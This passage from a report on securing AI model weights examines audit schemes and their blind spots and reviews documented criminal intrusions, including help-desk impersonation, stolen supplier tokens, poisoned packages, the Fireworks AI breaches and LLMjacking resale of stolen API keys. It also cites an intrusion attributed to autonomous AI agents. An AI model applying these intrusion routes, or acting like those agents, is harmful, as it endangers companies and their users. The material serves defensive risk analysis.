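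4. *Statement of applicability.* This document lists the chosen controls, the reasons for them and whether each is in place. The company also has to justify leaving out any Annex A control.
5. *Operation.* The company runs internal audits, reviews the results with senior management and corrects faults.
6. *Certification.* An outside certification body first checks the documents and the company's readiness, then examines how the system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewal.

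The risk assessment has the most influence on how well the weights are protected. Suppose a company scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk below 8. It scores the harm from theft of its weights at 5. If it scores the likelihood at 1 because it thinks criminals are very unlikely to try, the result is 5 and it can accept the risk. If it scores the likelihood at 2, the result is 10 and it has to act. An auditor can challenge an implausible score, but the standard doesn't specify the correct one, and few companies have any record of attempted weight theft on which to base an estimate.

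ISO 27001 has one advantage over SOC 2 here. It starts from the company's own information rather than from promises to customers, so weights inside the scope should appear in the risk assessment whether or not a customer cares about them. But the certificate gives outsiders little information. It describes the scope in a sentence or two and refers to the statement of applicability, which companies often keep private. Unlike a SOC 2 Type II report, it doesn't list the auditor's tests.

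### Example: MFA on the weight store

Suppose an AI company has a control that reads, "Everyone who opens the weight store logs in with MFA." For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor might ask for the evidence in this table.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The access policy | The company requires MFA | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| The rule in the identity provider | MFA is switched on, and for which groups | Ways into the store that bypass the identity provider, such as an API key |
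| A full list of accounts that can read the store | Whom the rule should cover | Copies of the weights kept elsewhere |
| Login records for a sample of accounts and dates | Those users gave a second proof | Other users, and session tokens stolen after login |
| Approvals for a sample of new permissions | A manager agreed to them | Whether the person needed the access |

The auditor should also check how the company produced the list of accounts, since a sample from an incomplete list proves little. An ISO auditor would ask for much of the same evidence and also trace the control back to the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. The relevant Annex A control calls for secure authentication but lets the company choose the method.

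If the company uses text-message codes, it can pass both audits, because the codes are a second proof of identity and so satisfy the control as written. The codes would still fall short of SL2, which requires hardware keys. A demanding auditor might object that text messages are a poor choice for files this valuable, particularly if the company's own risk assessment mentions SIM swaps, but neither scheme's wording automatically rules them out.

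The company also has a reason to word the control vaguely. If it had written "logs in with a FIDO key", an auditor who found three researchers using text-message codes would record an exception, but those researchers comply with a control that requires only "MFA". A company worried about its report may therefore prefer the weaker wording even when most of its staff use FIDO keys.

An audit can also miss the research cluster. The company might describe its system as "the public API and the customer console". The auditor then tests the servers that handle customers' prompts, where every employee needs MFA to log in. Researchers keep copies of the same model on a cluster that requires only a password. The SOC 2 report can still be accurate and free of exceptions, because the described system doesn't include the cluster. An ISO 27001 auditor has better grounds to ask about the cluster, since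 the public service depends on weights that come from it. The company could answer that a separate team manages the cluster and that new weights pass through a controlled transfer. That transfer protects the public service from a tampered model, but it doesn't protect the copies that remain on the cluster.

A third gap is that "everyone" in the control means people, so a backup program with a permanent API key doesn't violate it. The auditor will look at that key only if the company has another control that covers programs, or if the auditor thinks to ask why there isn't one.

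A customer can close all three gaps by asking for this wording instead: "Every person who can read any copy of the weights uses a FIDO key, and every program uses a credential that expires within an hour." The auditor could test this with nearly the same evidence, plus a search for copies. The audit would then cover a control at least as strong as the one RAND calls for at SL2.

### What AI developers state

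By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral all advertised SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, advertised a SOC 2 Type II report.

The publicly stated scope was often a list of products. OpenAI tied its SOC 2 report to its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Google's cloud certification covers named services, including the platform through which customers use its Gemini models. Neither these descriptions nor a SOC 2 or ISO logo on a developer's website shows whether the auditor examined the systems where researchers train new models and store unreleased ones. Those systems may well be in scope, but a reader would need the system description or the statement of applicability to know.

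Anthropic also advertised certification under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing the development and use of AI. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 27001 but deals mainly with topics such as responsible use and the effects of AI on people, so certification adds little evidence about protection against thieves.

### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor carries out tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American company that sells audit-preparation software, of helping hundreds of customers obtain certificates without real checks. The writer alleges that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms merely signed (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve has denied central parts of the allegations, which remain unproven.

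Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) adds that the fabricated evidence allegedly included minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place. Customers could supposedly accept it or do most of the work by hand. According to DeepDelver, Delve also had the conclusions and final reports ready before any outside review could happen. This accusation is more serious because the auditors' review is the one part of the process that is supposed to be independent.

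The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. DeepDelver claims that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had the same text, including the grammatical mistakes, with only details such as the customer's name and logo changed. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, states that 494 SOC 2 reports were analysed, 259 of them Type II, and that Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

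Delve replied that it doesn't issue reports. It said it is an automation platform that collects information and passes it to independent, licensed auditors, who alone write the final reports and opinions. It also said that it gives customers templates for documenting their processes, not ready-made evidence, and that it was investigating any leak. DeepDelver responded that Delve was shifting responsibility to its customers and had left several accusations unanswered, including the one about where the auditors really worked.

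Similar wording is weak evidence on its own. *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (AICPA, 2023) provides a model report, and audit firms reuse standard phrases for their opinions, so much of the text in two honest reports will match. System descriptions and test details for different companies should match much less. The leaked files were also drafts, so an auditor could in principle have corrected them later. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because an auditor who had tested a control should have a record of which accounts and dates they checked.

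Delve's reply could be true even if much of the accusation is also true, because outside auditors can sign every report without testing anything. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver hasn't verified the claims but considers them specific enough to take seriously, and blames a habit of treating SOC 2 as a "checkbox exercise".

Low prices may be part of the problem. Captain Compliance reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and a US health-privacy scheme. At an assumed $200 an hour, $10,000 would buy 50 hours of an auditor's time for all three, even if the software were free. Good software reduces the work because it can collect settings and lists of accounts automatically. But the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and usually wants a clean report soon, so an auditor who takes longer to ask awkward questions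 may lose the next contract.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. For an AI developer, the more practical danger comes from suppliers, because a hurried security team may review a new one just by asking for a SOC 2 report and filing it.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. It says many weak reports would be exposed by asking questions such as which systems the report covers, when the tests took place, what has changed since, and who the auditor was. It also recommends being suspicious if dozens of companies all report no incidents.

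### Paperwork and real improvements

People complained that audits reward paperwork before the Delve affair, and the complaint applies even where there is no fraud. An auditor needs evidence that can go into a file, so a company preparing for an audit spends its time on whatever produces that evidence. A signed record of a quarterly access review counts even if the manager clicked "approve" 200 times in five minutes. Cutting the number of people who can read the weights from 200 to 20 would do more against criminals, but it may make no difference to the auditor's opinion. The opinion piece *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes a gap between such documents and what happens inside a supplier. Chio runs a company called Coverbase.

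Audits are most useful to companies that start out disorganized. A young AI company may have no list of its servers, no record of who has access to what, and former employees whose accounts still work. AICPA's points of focus include keeping an inventory of information assets, removing access that people no longer need, and reviewing permissions periodically. A company that does these things seriously for its first audit will probably find forgotten copies of data and unused accounts, both of which criminals exploit. Having to show evidence for a whole period also makes it harder for a company to turn on a control for one day and then drop it.

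Audits also give security staff leverage inside the company. An engineer who ignores a request from the security team may act when a missed access review could delay a large sale. Customers have some leverage too, since they can refuse to buy without a report that covers the systems they care about. But most customers care about their own data, so pressure to include the weights is more likely to come from investors, insurers and governments, or from developers that have another company host their weights. Those developers are the host's customers, and they have good reason to ask whether the host's report covers the machines that run their models.

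There is little public evidence on whether companies with SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates have fewer break-ins. The insurance figures for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme are encouraging, but that scheme prescribes particular technical controls, while SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would have the same selection problem as the insurance data. It would also be distorted because both schemes require companies to look for incidents, so a newly certified company might report more break-ins only because it has started to notice them.

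A better study would follow companies from before their first audit until some years after it, and compare them with similar companies audited later. It would count incidents that outsiders can observe, such as stolen data offered for sale or company passwords in infostealer collections. Even this study would mostly measure common attacks. To find out whether a certified company can keep a determined group away from its weights, testers would have to try to reach the weights, as SL2's penetration test requires, with the research cluster in scope.

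## Criminal groups against large companies with baseline controls

Criminal attacks test a control more directly than audits, which check samples of evidence that it works. Some attacks on large companies outside the AI industry are well documented in court cases, a government inquiry and a parliamentary hearing. Five stand out: the Lapsus$ group's attacks in 2021 and 2022, the 2023 attack on the casino operator MGM Resorts, the 2024 thefts from customers of the cloud data company Snowflake, the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), and the 2025 theft of access tokens from the software company Salesloft. A sixth, a 2026 campaign against single sign-on accounts, is less well documented.

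A control can fail to stop an intruder in three ways. It is *absent* if the company hadn't switched it on where the intruder came in. It is *present with a gap* if the company had it, but an exception, a weak fallback or a careless recovery process let the intruder through. It is *working but bypassed* if it worked as intended but the intruder took a route it doesn't cover. A company can fix an absent control by implementing the rest of the SL2 list and a gap by enforcing the list more strictly, but a bypass requires a different control.

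### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

Between February and October 2024, a Canadian named Connor Moucka and his accomplices used stolen logins to copy the data of at least 165 companies. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the ransoms at over $2.5 million and the companies' losses at over $9.5 million. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies the provider, which the Justice Department doesn't name, as Snowflake and reports that the stolen data included call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers.

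Infostealer malware, often on personal computers, had stolen the passwords, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told the technology news site TechTarget. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that some of the malware was on contractors' machines, and that credentials for 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had already been exposed. After logging in, the thieves had few steps left because each account gave direct access to the stored data.

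Missing MFA explains these thefts. Mandiant told Dark Reading (*Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues*) that MFA would have prevented them and that it had found no sign of the thieves bypassing MFA. Mandiant worked with Snowflake to notify the victims, and Snowflake had an interest in its customers' settings being blamed, but the guilty plea also describes stolen logins.

The accounts lacked other controls besides MFA. Some passwords hadn't been changed in four years, and the accounts accepted logins from any internet address. Restricting logins to each company's own network would probably have stopped most of the thefts too. Following NIST's rule to change a password when there is evidence of theft would probably have done the same, if the companies had checked for such evidence.

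Mandiant's judgement applies only to these logins. A group that met MFA everywhere might have tried stolen session tokens next. Still, trying old passwords at hundreds of companies is the kind of opportunistic attack that SL1 and SL2 are meant to stop, and even a text-message code would have blocked it.

### Callers, prompts and help desks

Lapsus$ got into companies that used MFA. The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, drew on information from nearly 40 organisations and individuals. It counted eight to ten known Lapsus$ members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, some of them teenagers. It also studied several similar groups, because investigators often couldn't tell which group had carried out which attack.

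These groups got around multi-factor authentication in several ways. They took over phone numbers through SIM swaps. They repeatedly sent employees login prompts, sometimes late at night, and in a few cases posed as the help desk in a chat message and told the employee to approve. They also phoned the real help desk, answered the security questions with facts they had looked up, and had the login reset. Some paid employees for their passwords and approvals.

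Once inside, the intruders found credentials that staff had written down. The board's examples include administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, AWS keys in Slack, and a powerful credential in a script in a shared folder, like the backup program's key in the imagined intrusion. Some intruders then registered their own devices for MFA. One security company estimated that 40–60% of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions.

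Much of what the attackers stole was source code, which is probably the closest match to model weights. Like weights, source code is a company's own intellectual property, engineers need it every day, and nobody can recall it after publication. Lapsus$ published 37 GB of code from one technology company, covering more than 250 projects. The board also lists 190 GB of code from another company and 50 TB of data that attackers copied from a government agency outside the US and then deleted. The 50 TB is equivalent to fifty copies of a 1 TB model. However, the board's list mixes confirmed disclosures with press reports and the attackers' own claims, so the larger figures are uncertain.

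It isn't clear how much money Lapsus$ made. The FBI found no evidence that any victims had paid it a ransom, but other experts told the board that some had.

The M&S attack also began with impersonation. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, described it at a British parliamentary hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On 17 April 2025 the intruders posed as a specific person whose details they had, and got in partly through a third party. M&S noticed them two days later, on Easter Saturday, but did not hear from them until about a week after the break-in.

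Norman said that M&S had tripled its security staff to 80 and doubled its spending over the previous two or three years. He mentioned two-factor login among the defences a company should have, but didn't say whether the account in question used it or what the impostor asked for. A help-desk reset would fit his description. He also said that about 50,000 people work on M&S's systems, so an attacker only has to succeed with one of them, and that its mix of old and new systems was hard to divide into isolated parts.

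M&S shut down many of its systems to contain the attack. Its chairman, Archie Norman, estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance, and the online shop stayed closed for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). M&S detected the attackers after two days, which is quick compared with the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations but long enough to copy a 1 TB model.

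The cost of the MGM attack is much better documented than how the attackers got in. Press reports at the time said that a caller had posed as an employee and persuaded the help desk to reset a login. Hotel Dive, a trade publication, calls it only an "alleged social engineering attack". MGM estimated in a company filing that the attack reduced its profit by $100 million (Palmeri, 2023), about a tenth of its earnings for the same quarter a year earlier (S&P Global, 2023). Hotel Dive later put the damage closer to $132 million. The casino company Caesars also disclosed an attack that autumn but kept operating normally.

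Silent Push described the 2026 campaign, which uses live fake login pages to target single sign-on accounts. It exploits the weakness of login codes and prompts, which some companies still accept. The number of break-ins and the losses are unknown.

A different campaign from the same months would work even where every employee has a FIDO key. Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who investigate intrusions for Google, describe a group that stole data from American law firms, financial companies and other professional firms between January and May and then extorted them. It targeted dozens of organisations. The group's callers pose as IT support, with a pretext such as a data migration or an invoice, and persuade an employee to start a screen-sharing session. If the employee is already logged in, the caller can then get into the company's systems without another login.

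### Access through suppliers

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot for company websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, using tokens that Salesloft held. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of customers' data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, though some of these may have lost no data.

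On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but it didn't mention any stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google reported the thefts six days later. The thieves had also targeted tokens for other services connected to Drift, including email (Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens*, 2025).

MFA made no difference because nobody logged in. Salesforce treated the requests as coming from Drift, which the customers had authorised. Even if the thieves took the tokens as late as 30 June, the tokens still worked 39 days later. Shorter token lifetimes alone might not have helped, since the thieves also had refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. A customer could have limited what Drift was allowed to read, or set an alarm for unusually large exports.

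Cloudflare was one of the victims. Its hardware keys had stopped phishers in 2022, but they did not stop attackers from stealing customer support records through Drift three years later.

The stolen records could also give the thieves access to other systems, because customers often paste passwords and keys into support requests. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported that the thieves searched the data for keys to AWS and Snowflake accounts.

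Attackers can also get in through suppliers' staff. In January 2022, intruders took over the computer of a support contractor who worked for an outsourcing firm that served Okta, the identity provider. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the real targets were Okta's customers. A customer could have had excellent security and reviewed Okta carefully without ever having heard of the outsourcing firm.

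### The six cases compared

The classifications in the table are judgements, and those for MGM and M&S are tentative. A help-desk reset counts as a gap because account recovery is part of the login system.

| Case | Way in | Time | Loss | Failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsus$ and similar groups, 2021–22 | SIM swaps, repeated prompts, help-desk resets, bribes, suppliers | Varied, often fast | Source code and other data, up to terabytes | Mostly present with a gap | Strong on methods, weaker on amounts |
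| MGM, 2023 | Reportedly a call to the help desk | Not established | $100 million or more in profit | Probably present with a gap | Strong on cost, weak on the way in |
| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Stolen passwords | Nine months for the whole series | Data of at least 165 companies; over $9.5 million | Absent | Strong: guilty plea and investigators' findings |
| M&S, 2025 | Impersonation, with a third party involved | Noticed after two days | About £300 million in profit | Probably present with a gap | Good on dates and cost, thin on the way in |
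| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens stolen from a supplier | Up to four months at the supplier, then 11 days of exports | Data of up to about 700 organisations | Working but bypassed | Strong on the route, no total for the cost |
| Single sign-on accounts, 2026 | Fake login pages operated live | Still active in 2026 | Unknown | Present with a gap, where companies accept codes | Good on the method, weak on results |

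Missing MFA explains the Snowflake thefts but none of the other incidents. Supplier tokens fully explain the Drift thefts. Help-desk resets are well documented for the groups the board studied, but they are only the most likely explanation for the MGM and M&S incidents.

None of the accounts of these cases involves an unknown software flaw. The board heard that some groups got in through known flaws, all of which had patches available. The intruders mostly relied on people who could legitimately give them access, such as a help-desk clerk, a tired engineer, a phone company's employee or a supplier. This fits the high scores that RAND's experts gave social engineering.

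FIDO keys with no weaker fallback would have stopped the attacks that used stolen passwords, SIM swaps, repeated prompts and fake pages. The board also found that these keys resisted attack better than any other login method. The keys would not have stopped a help-desk reset, a screen-sharing call, a bribed employee or a stolen supplier token. RAND's stricter rules on insiders and suppliers begin only at SL3.

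### How criminals divide the work

Many of these attackers bought or rented part of what they needed. An attack can involve four kinds of specialist:

- Sellers of access. Infostealer operators collect passwords and session tokens in bulk, and access brokers sell working entry to particular companies.
- Callers. They research employees, phone them or the help desk, and talk their way to a login. Some of the groups the board studied could do this in several languages. They can also hire help, and Lapsus$ offered phone-company staff up to $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps.
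- Malware renters. A ransomware operation develops the software that locks a victim's files and lets others use it, usually for a share of the ransom. Norman believed that the M&S attack had a separate instigator who worked with DragonForce, an operation of this type.
- Extortionists. They threaten to publish the data, negotiate, and sell what the victim won't pay for. Moucka and his accomplices advertised stolen data on three criminal forums and on Telegram.

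The same person can do more than one of these jobs, and criminals can get help from people who are supposed to be helping their victims. According to the Justice Department, Angelo Martino, who worked for a company that helps ransomware victims, secretly gave victims' confidential information to the BlackCat gang so that it could demand larger ransoms, and later joined in the attacks himself.

This market lowers the skill and money that each group needs. An infostealer operator spreads the cost of infecting thousands of computers over many buyers. The operator doesn't have to know which infected laptop belongs to an engineer at a valuable company, because buyers can search for that. Someone who is good at tricking employees over the phone but can't write malware can work with a ransomware developer who doesn't speak fluent English. If a login turns out to be useless, the buyer has lost only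 a small sum and can buy another.

The board estimated that starting such an attack costs a few thousand dollars, even against a well-defended organisation. That is well within the $10,000 RAND allows an OC2 attacker. RAND assumes that an OC2 attacker starts without access to the target, but a lone criminal on that budget can buy a working login and so start with access that RAND expects only an insider or a stronger group to have. Bribing a phone-company employee for four weeks at Lapsus$'s top rate would cost $80,000, which is still less than a tenth of the OC3 budget.

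But the market mainly sells what many buyers want, such as logins and ransomware. Very few criminals need a way to find one company's weights and copy them unnoticed, so a group would probably have to do that part itself. The groups in the board's review were often bad at this. Some took whatever data was easiest to reach and missed more valuable data. In at least one case, the attackers boasted publicly about their access while they still had it, and the victim cut them off before they had finished copying.

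### Why the cases can't give a success rate

These cases are known because the defences failed, so they don't show how often the defences succeed. Suppose that criminals break into five companies with a complete baseline in one year. The five case reports would be the same whether the criminals had tried ten such companies, in which case the baseline stopped them half the time, or 1,000, in which case it stopped them 99.5% of the time.

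The board also heard about failed attacks. Companies with app-based or token-based MFA, or with good intrusion detection, were especially resilient. Lapsus$ also tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and US Defense Department staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. However, the board doesn't say how many attacks failed, and several known victims declined to take part in its review.

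Some successful attacks are also missing from the public record. Norman told the committee that M&S had reason to believe two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Copying files is much easier to hide than an attack that closes an online shop or breaks a casino's systems, so the record probably underrepresents the kind of theft that matters most for model weights.

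The victims also weren't shown to meet SL2 in full. Many of Snowflake's customers didn't even meet SL1's login rules, and M&S had to protect old systems and far more users than a typical AI company. One could fairly argue that none of these attacks defeated a complete SL2 programme. That argument is good for attacks that FIDO keys stop, but weaker for those that use help-desk resets or supplier tokens, which the full SL2 list wouldn't necessarily prevent.

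The stolen files were also less separated from everyday work than weights should be. Salespeople, support staff and outside apps all need customer records, and much of a software company needs the source code. At SL2, the weights stay on servers with their own permissions, and a website chatbot doesn't need a token for them. Most of the routes in these cases would only get an intruder into an employee's account or an office application. But those are the places where Lapsus$ found keys in chat messages and the Drift thieves searched for AWS keys, and a single such key could give access to the weight store.

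## Criminal intrusions at AI companies

Criminals have broken into several companies that build or host AI models and stolen internal messages, customer data and many API keys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international group of researchers wrote for governments, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Ten months later, an intrusion at the hosting company Fireworks AI affected some customers' incomplete models, and it is still unclear whether anyone copied them.

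The finding is consistent with RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks. The Meta and Mistral leaks apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately, not from break-ins.

### Early cases

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual. They told staff about the incident in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

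Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, disclosed an intrusion in mid-2024. According to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, an outsider may have accessed some of the "secrets" (passwords, keys and tokens) that customers had stored for their online demos. Hugging Face cancelled the affected tokens and moved the secrets into a key management system, a control that RAND lists at SL2. The company therefore added this part of the baseline only after the intrusion.

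In November 2025 an intruder broke into Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details among the stolen data. OpenAI said the thief had not obtained passwords, payment details or government IDs, and that its investigation, then still under way, had found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems. A web analytics firm doesn't need access to model weights, so the breach is little evidence of how well OpenAI protects them. The stolen email addresses would mainly help someone send convincing phishing messages to developers.

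### Poisoned software packages

In 2026 criminals reached AI companies through free software packages. A developer's computer or an automated build system downloads a new version of a package and runs it with the permissions of whoever installed it. If a criminal has tampered with that version, it can copy every key those permissions allow it to read.

LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from many providers, is an attractive target because it often holds a key for each provider. A malicious release led to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. The files of such a company may reveal what its customers are training their models to do, but the company doesn't need its customers' weights. Head Topics' *October Cyberattacks Highlight Supply Chain Risks in Cloud and AI Infrastructure* describes another malicious LiteLLM release,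 on 21 October, which stayed online for about two hours and collected credentials from cloud services, browsers and AI accounts. A company that waits a week before installing routine new versions would not have installed it.

The criminal group TeamPCP also tampered with TanStack, a set of popular packages for building websites, in an attack that affected two OpenAI employees' devices. The group reportedly offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000, a fortieth of the budget RAND allows an OC3 operation. It may have exaggerated the number to attract buyers. Code repositories rarely contain large models because the files are too big, but they may well contain keys. In September, Mistral denied that it had suffered a second breach.

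Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the July intrusion at the company to an autonomous system of AI agents.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other businesses and helps them train models. It has more than 10,000 customers and advertised a SOC 2 Type II report. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

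Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Somebody had used internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which are programs that test a model. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and API keys. Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks later linked the intrusion to a well-known, profit-motivated criminal group, but Fireworks didn't name it.

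Uber, one of the affected customers, said the credentials were an employee's login, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It isn't clear how the group got the login or whether a hardware key would have stopped them.

The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed and stopped them the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed person who said that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks didn't say who was responsible, so it's unclear whether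 the same group carried out both intrusions.

Fireworks' description of the first intrusion changed considerably between its October bulletin and its notice of 9 November:

| | October bulletin | Notice of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Accessed in evaluation jobs, for a limited number of accounts | Affected, for a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing information | Not known to be affected | Affected |
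| Datasets | No evidence of access | Affected, for a limited set of accounts |
| Customers' models | No evidence of access | "Incomplete models" affected, for a limited set of accounts |

Fireworks explained that it knew only about the stored secrets when it published the bulletin. That is plausible, since investigators often need weeks to go through the logs. Fireworks had also written in October that it had no evidence of access to personal information. But one customer, Uber, knew more long before the notice. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup* reports that Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October and that Uber determined on 13 October that the hackers had accessed drivers' personal data. On 7 November Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting that Fireworks had found no evidence of access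 to models or training data. Uber may not have shared its finding, or Fireworks may have wanted to confirm it first.

A company's early statement that it has "no evidence" of access to its models is weak reassurance. It may mean that investigators have checked the logs and found nothing, or that they haven't finished checking. If the logs don't record reads of individual files, which AWS doesn't log by default, the evidence may never exist.

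### Whether anyone copied the weights

Fireworks described what happened to the models as "impact", which could cover reading, copying, changing or deleting a file. Inc. Russia writes that the company listed model weights among the compromised information, along with datasets and billing details. This is some evidence that intruders reached the weight files themselves and not just descriptions of models, but it comes from one secondary report and doesn't establish whether the files left Fireworks' systems.

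"Incomplete" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the model hadn't finished training or that some of its files were missing. A thief could run a partly trained model and might train it further, but a model with missing files might be useless.

There is circumstantial evidence that the intruders copied model files. They took other data from customers' accounts, including Uber drivers' records, so they could probably also have copied model files from accounts they entered the same way. The files may have been small enough to copy quickly. Companies often adapt an open-weight model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. At 1 Gbit/s, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 GB) takes 19 minutes to copy, while an adapter with 0.5% as many weights (0.7 GB) takes less than six seconds. Alarms and transfer speed limits that might catch the theft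 of a frontier model would probably miss a file that small.

Public evidence indicates that criminals reached some customers' models at Fireworks, but nobody has confirmed that they copied any. Copying those models would still differ from stealing a closed frontier model. If the models were adapted from open-weight ones, the thieves would gain only what the customers had added, which might interest a competitor more than a criminal.

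### What happened to Fireworks' customers

The customers' accounts are more specific. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) covers the workspace app Notion, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) covers Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers.

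| Customer | What the thieves obtained | What the customer says about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers | No misuse found so far |
| Notion | Transcripts of AI chats from under 1% of workspaces | Its own systems untouched; no sign that saved notes were affected |
| Cursor | Records of AI coding sessions, then support data, archived code and credentials | Production systems, customers' code repositories and users in Privacy Mode untouched |

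Notion's understanding of the damage changed much as Fireworks' had. After a first warning on 2 November, the damage seemed limited to synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and by 8 November Notion had confirmed the list.

At Cursor, one leaked key led to an attack on thousands of programmers:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key.
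2. The attacker used it to copy records of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's office tools, where the attacker found archived code and more credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered version of a popular extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, in Cursor's extension store. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users.
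5. The tampered version tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each user's computer. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor said that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

The first key allowed only read access to one storage area, as least privilege requires, but the files there contained other keys with wider permissions. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that Cursor used Fireworks to train models as well as run them. A company that trains models on rented machines also depends on the host's controls to protect its weights, however good its own controls are.

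### LLMjacking

Fireworks says the evidence from the first intrusion points to LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says the practice emerged in May 2024 and that an underground market has since grown around it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises the most detailed account so far, which Google's threat researchers and Mandiant published in November 2026.

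An attack usually starts with a stolen credential, such as an API key in a public code repository or the session token of a company's cloud administrator. The thief tests the key with a request too small to trigger an alarm. A thief with wider access to the cloud account can create more keys and switch on more expensive models. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts to get around usage limits, and monitored the victim's bill to see the financial damage (TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*).

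Many thieves pass the access on to others instead of using it themselves. Google found that some groups break in and others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it. Subscribers send their prompts to the mixer, which forwards each one with a stolen key. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the best models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

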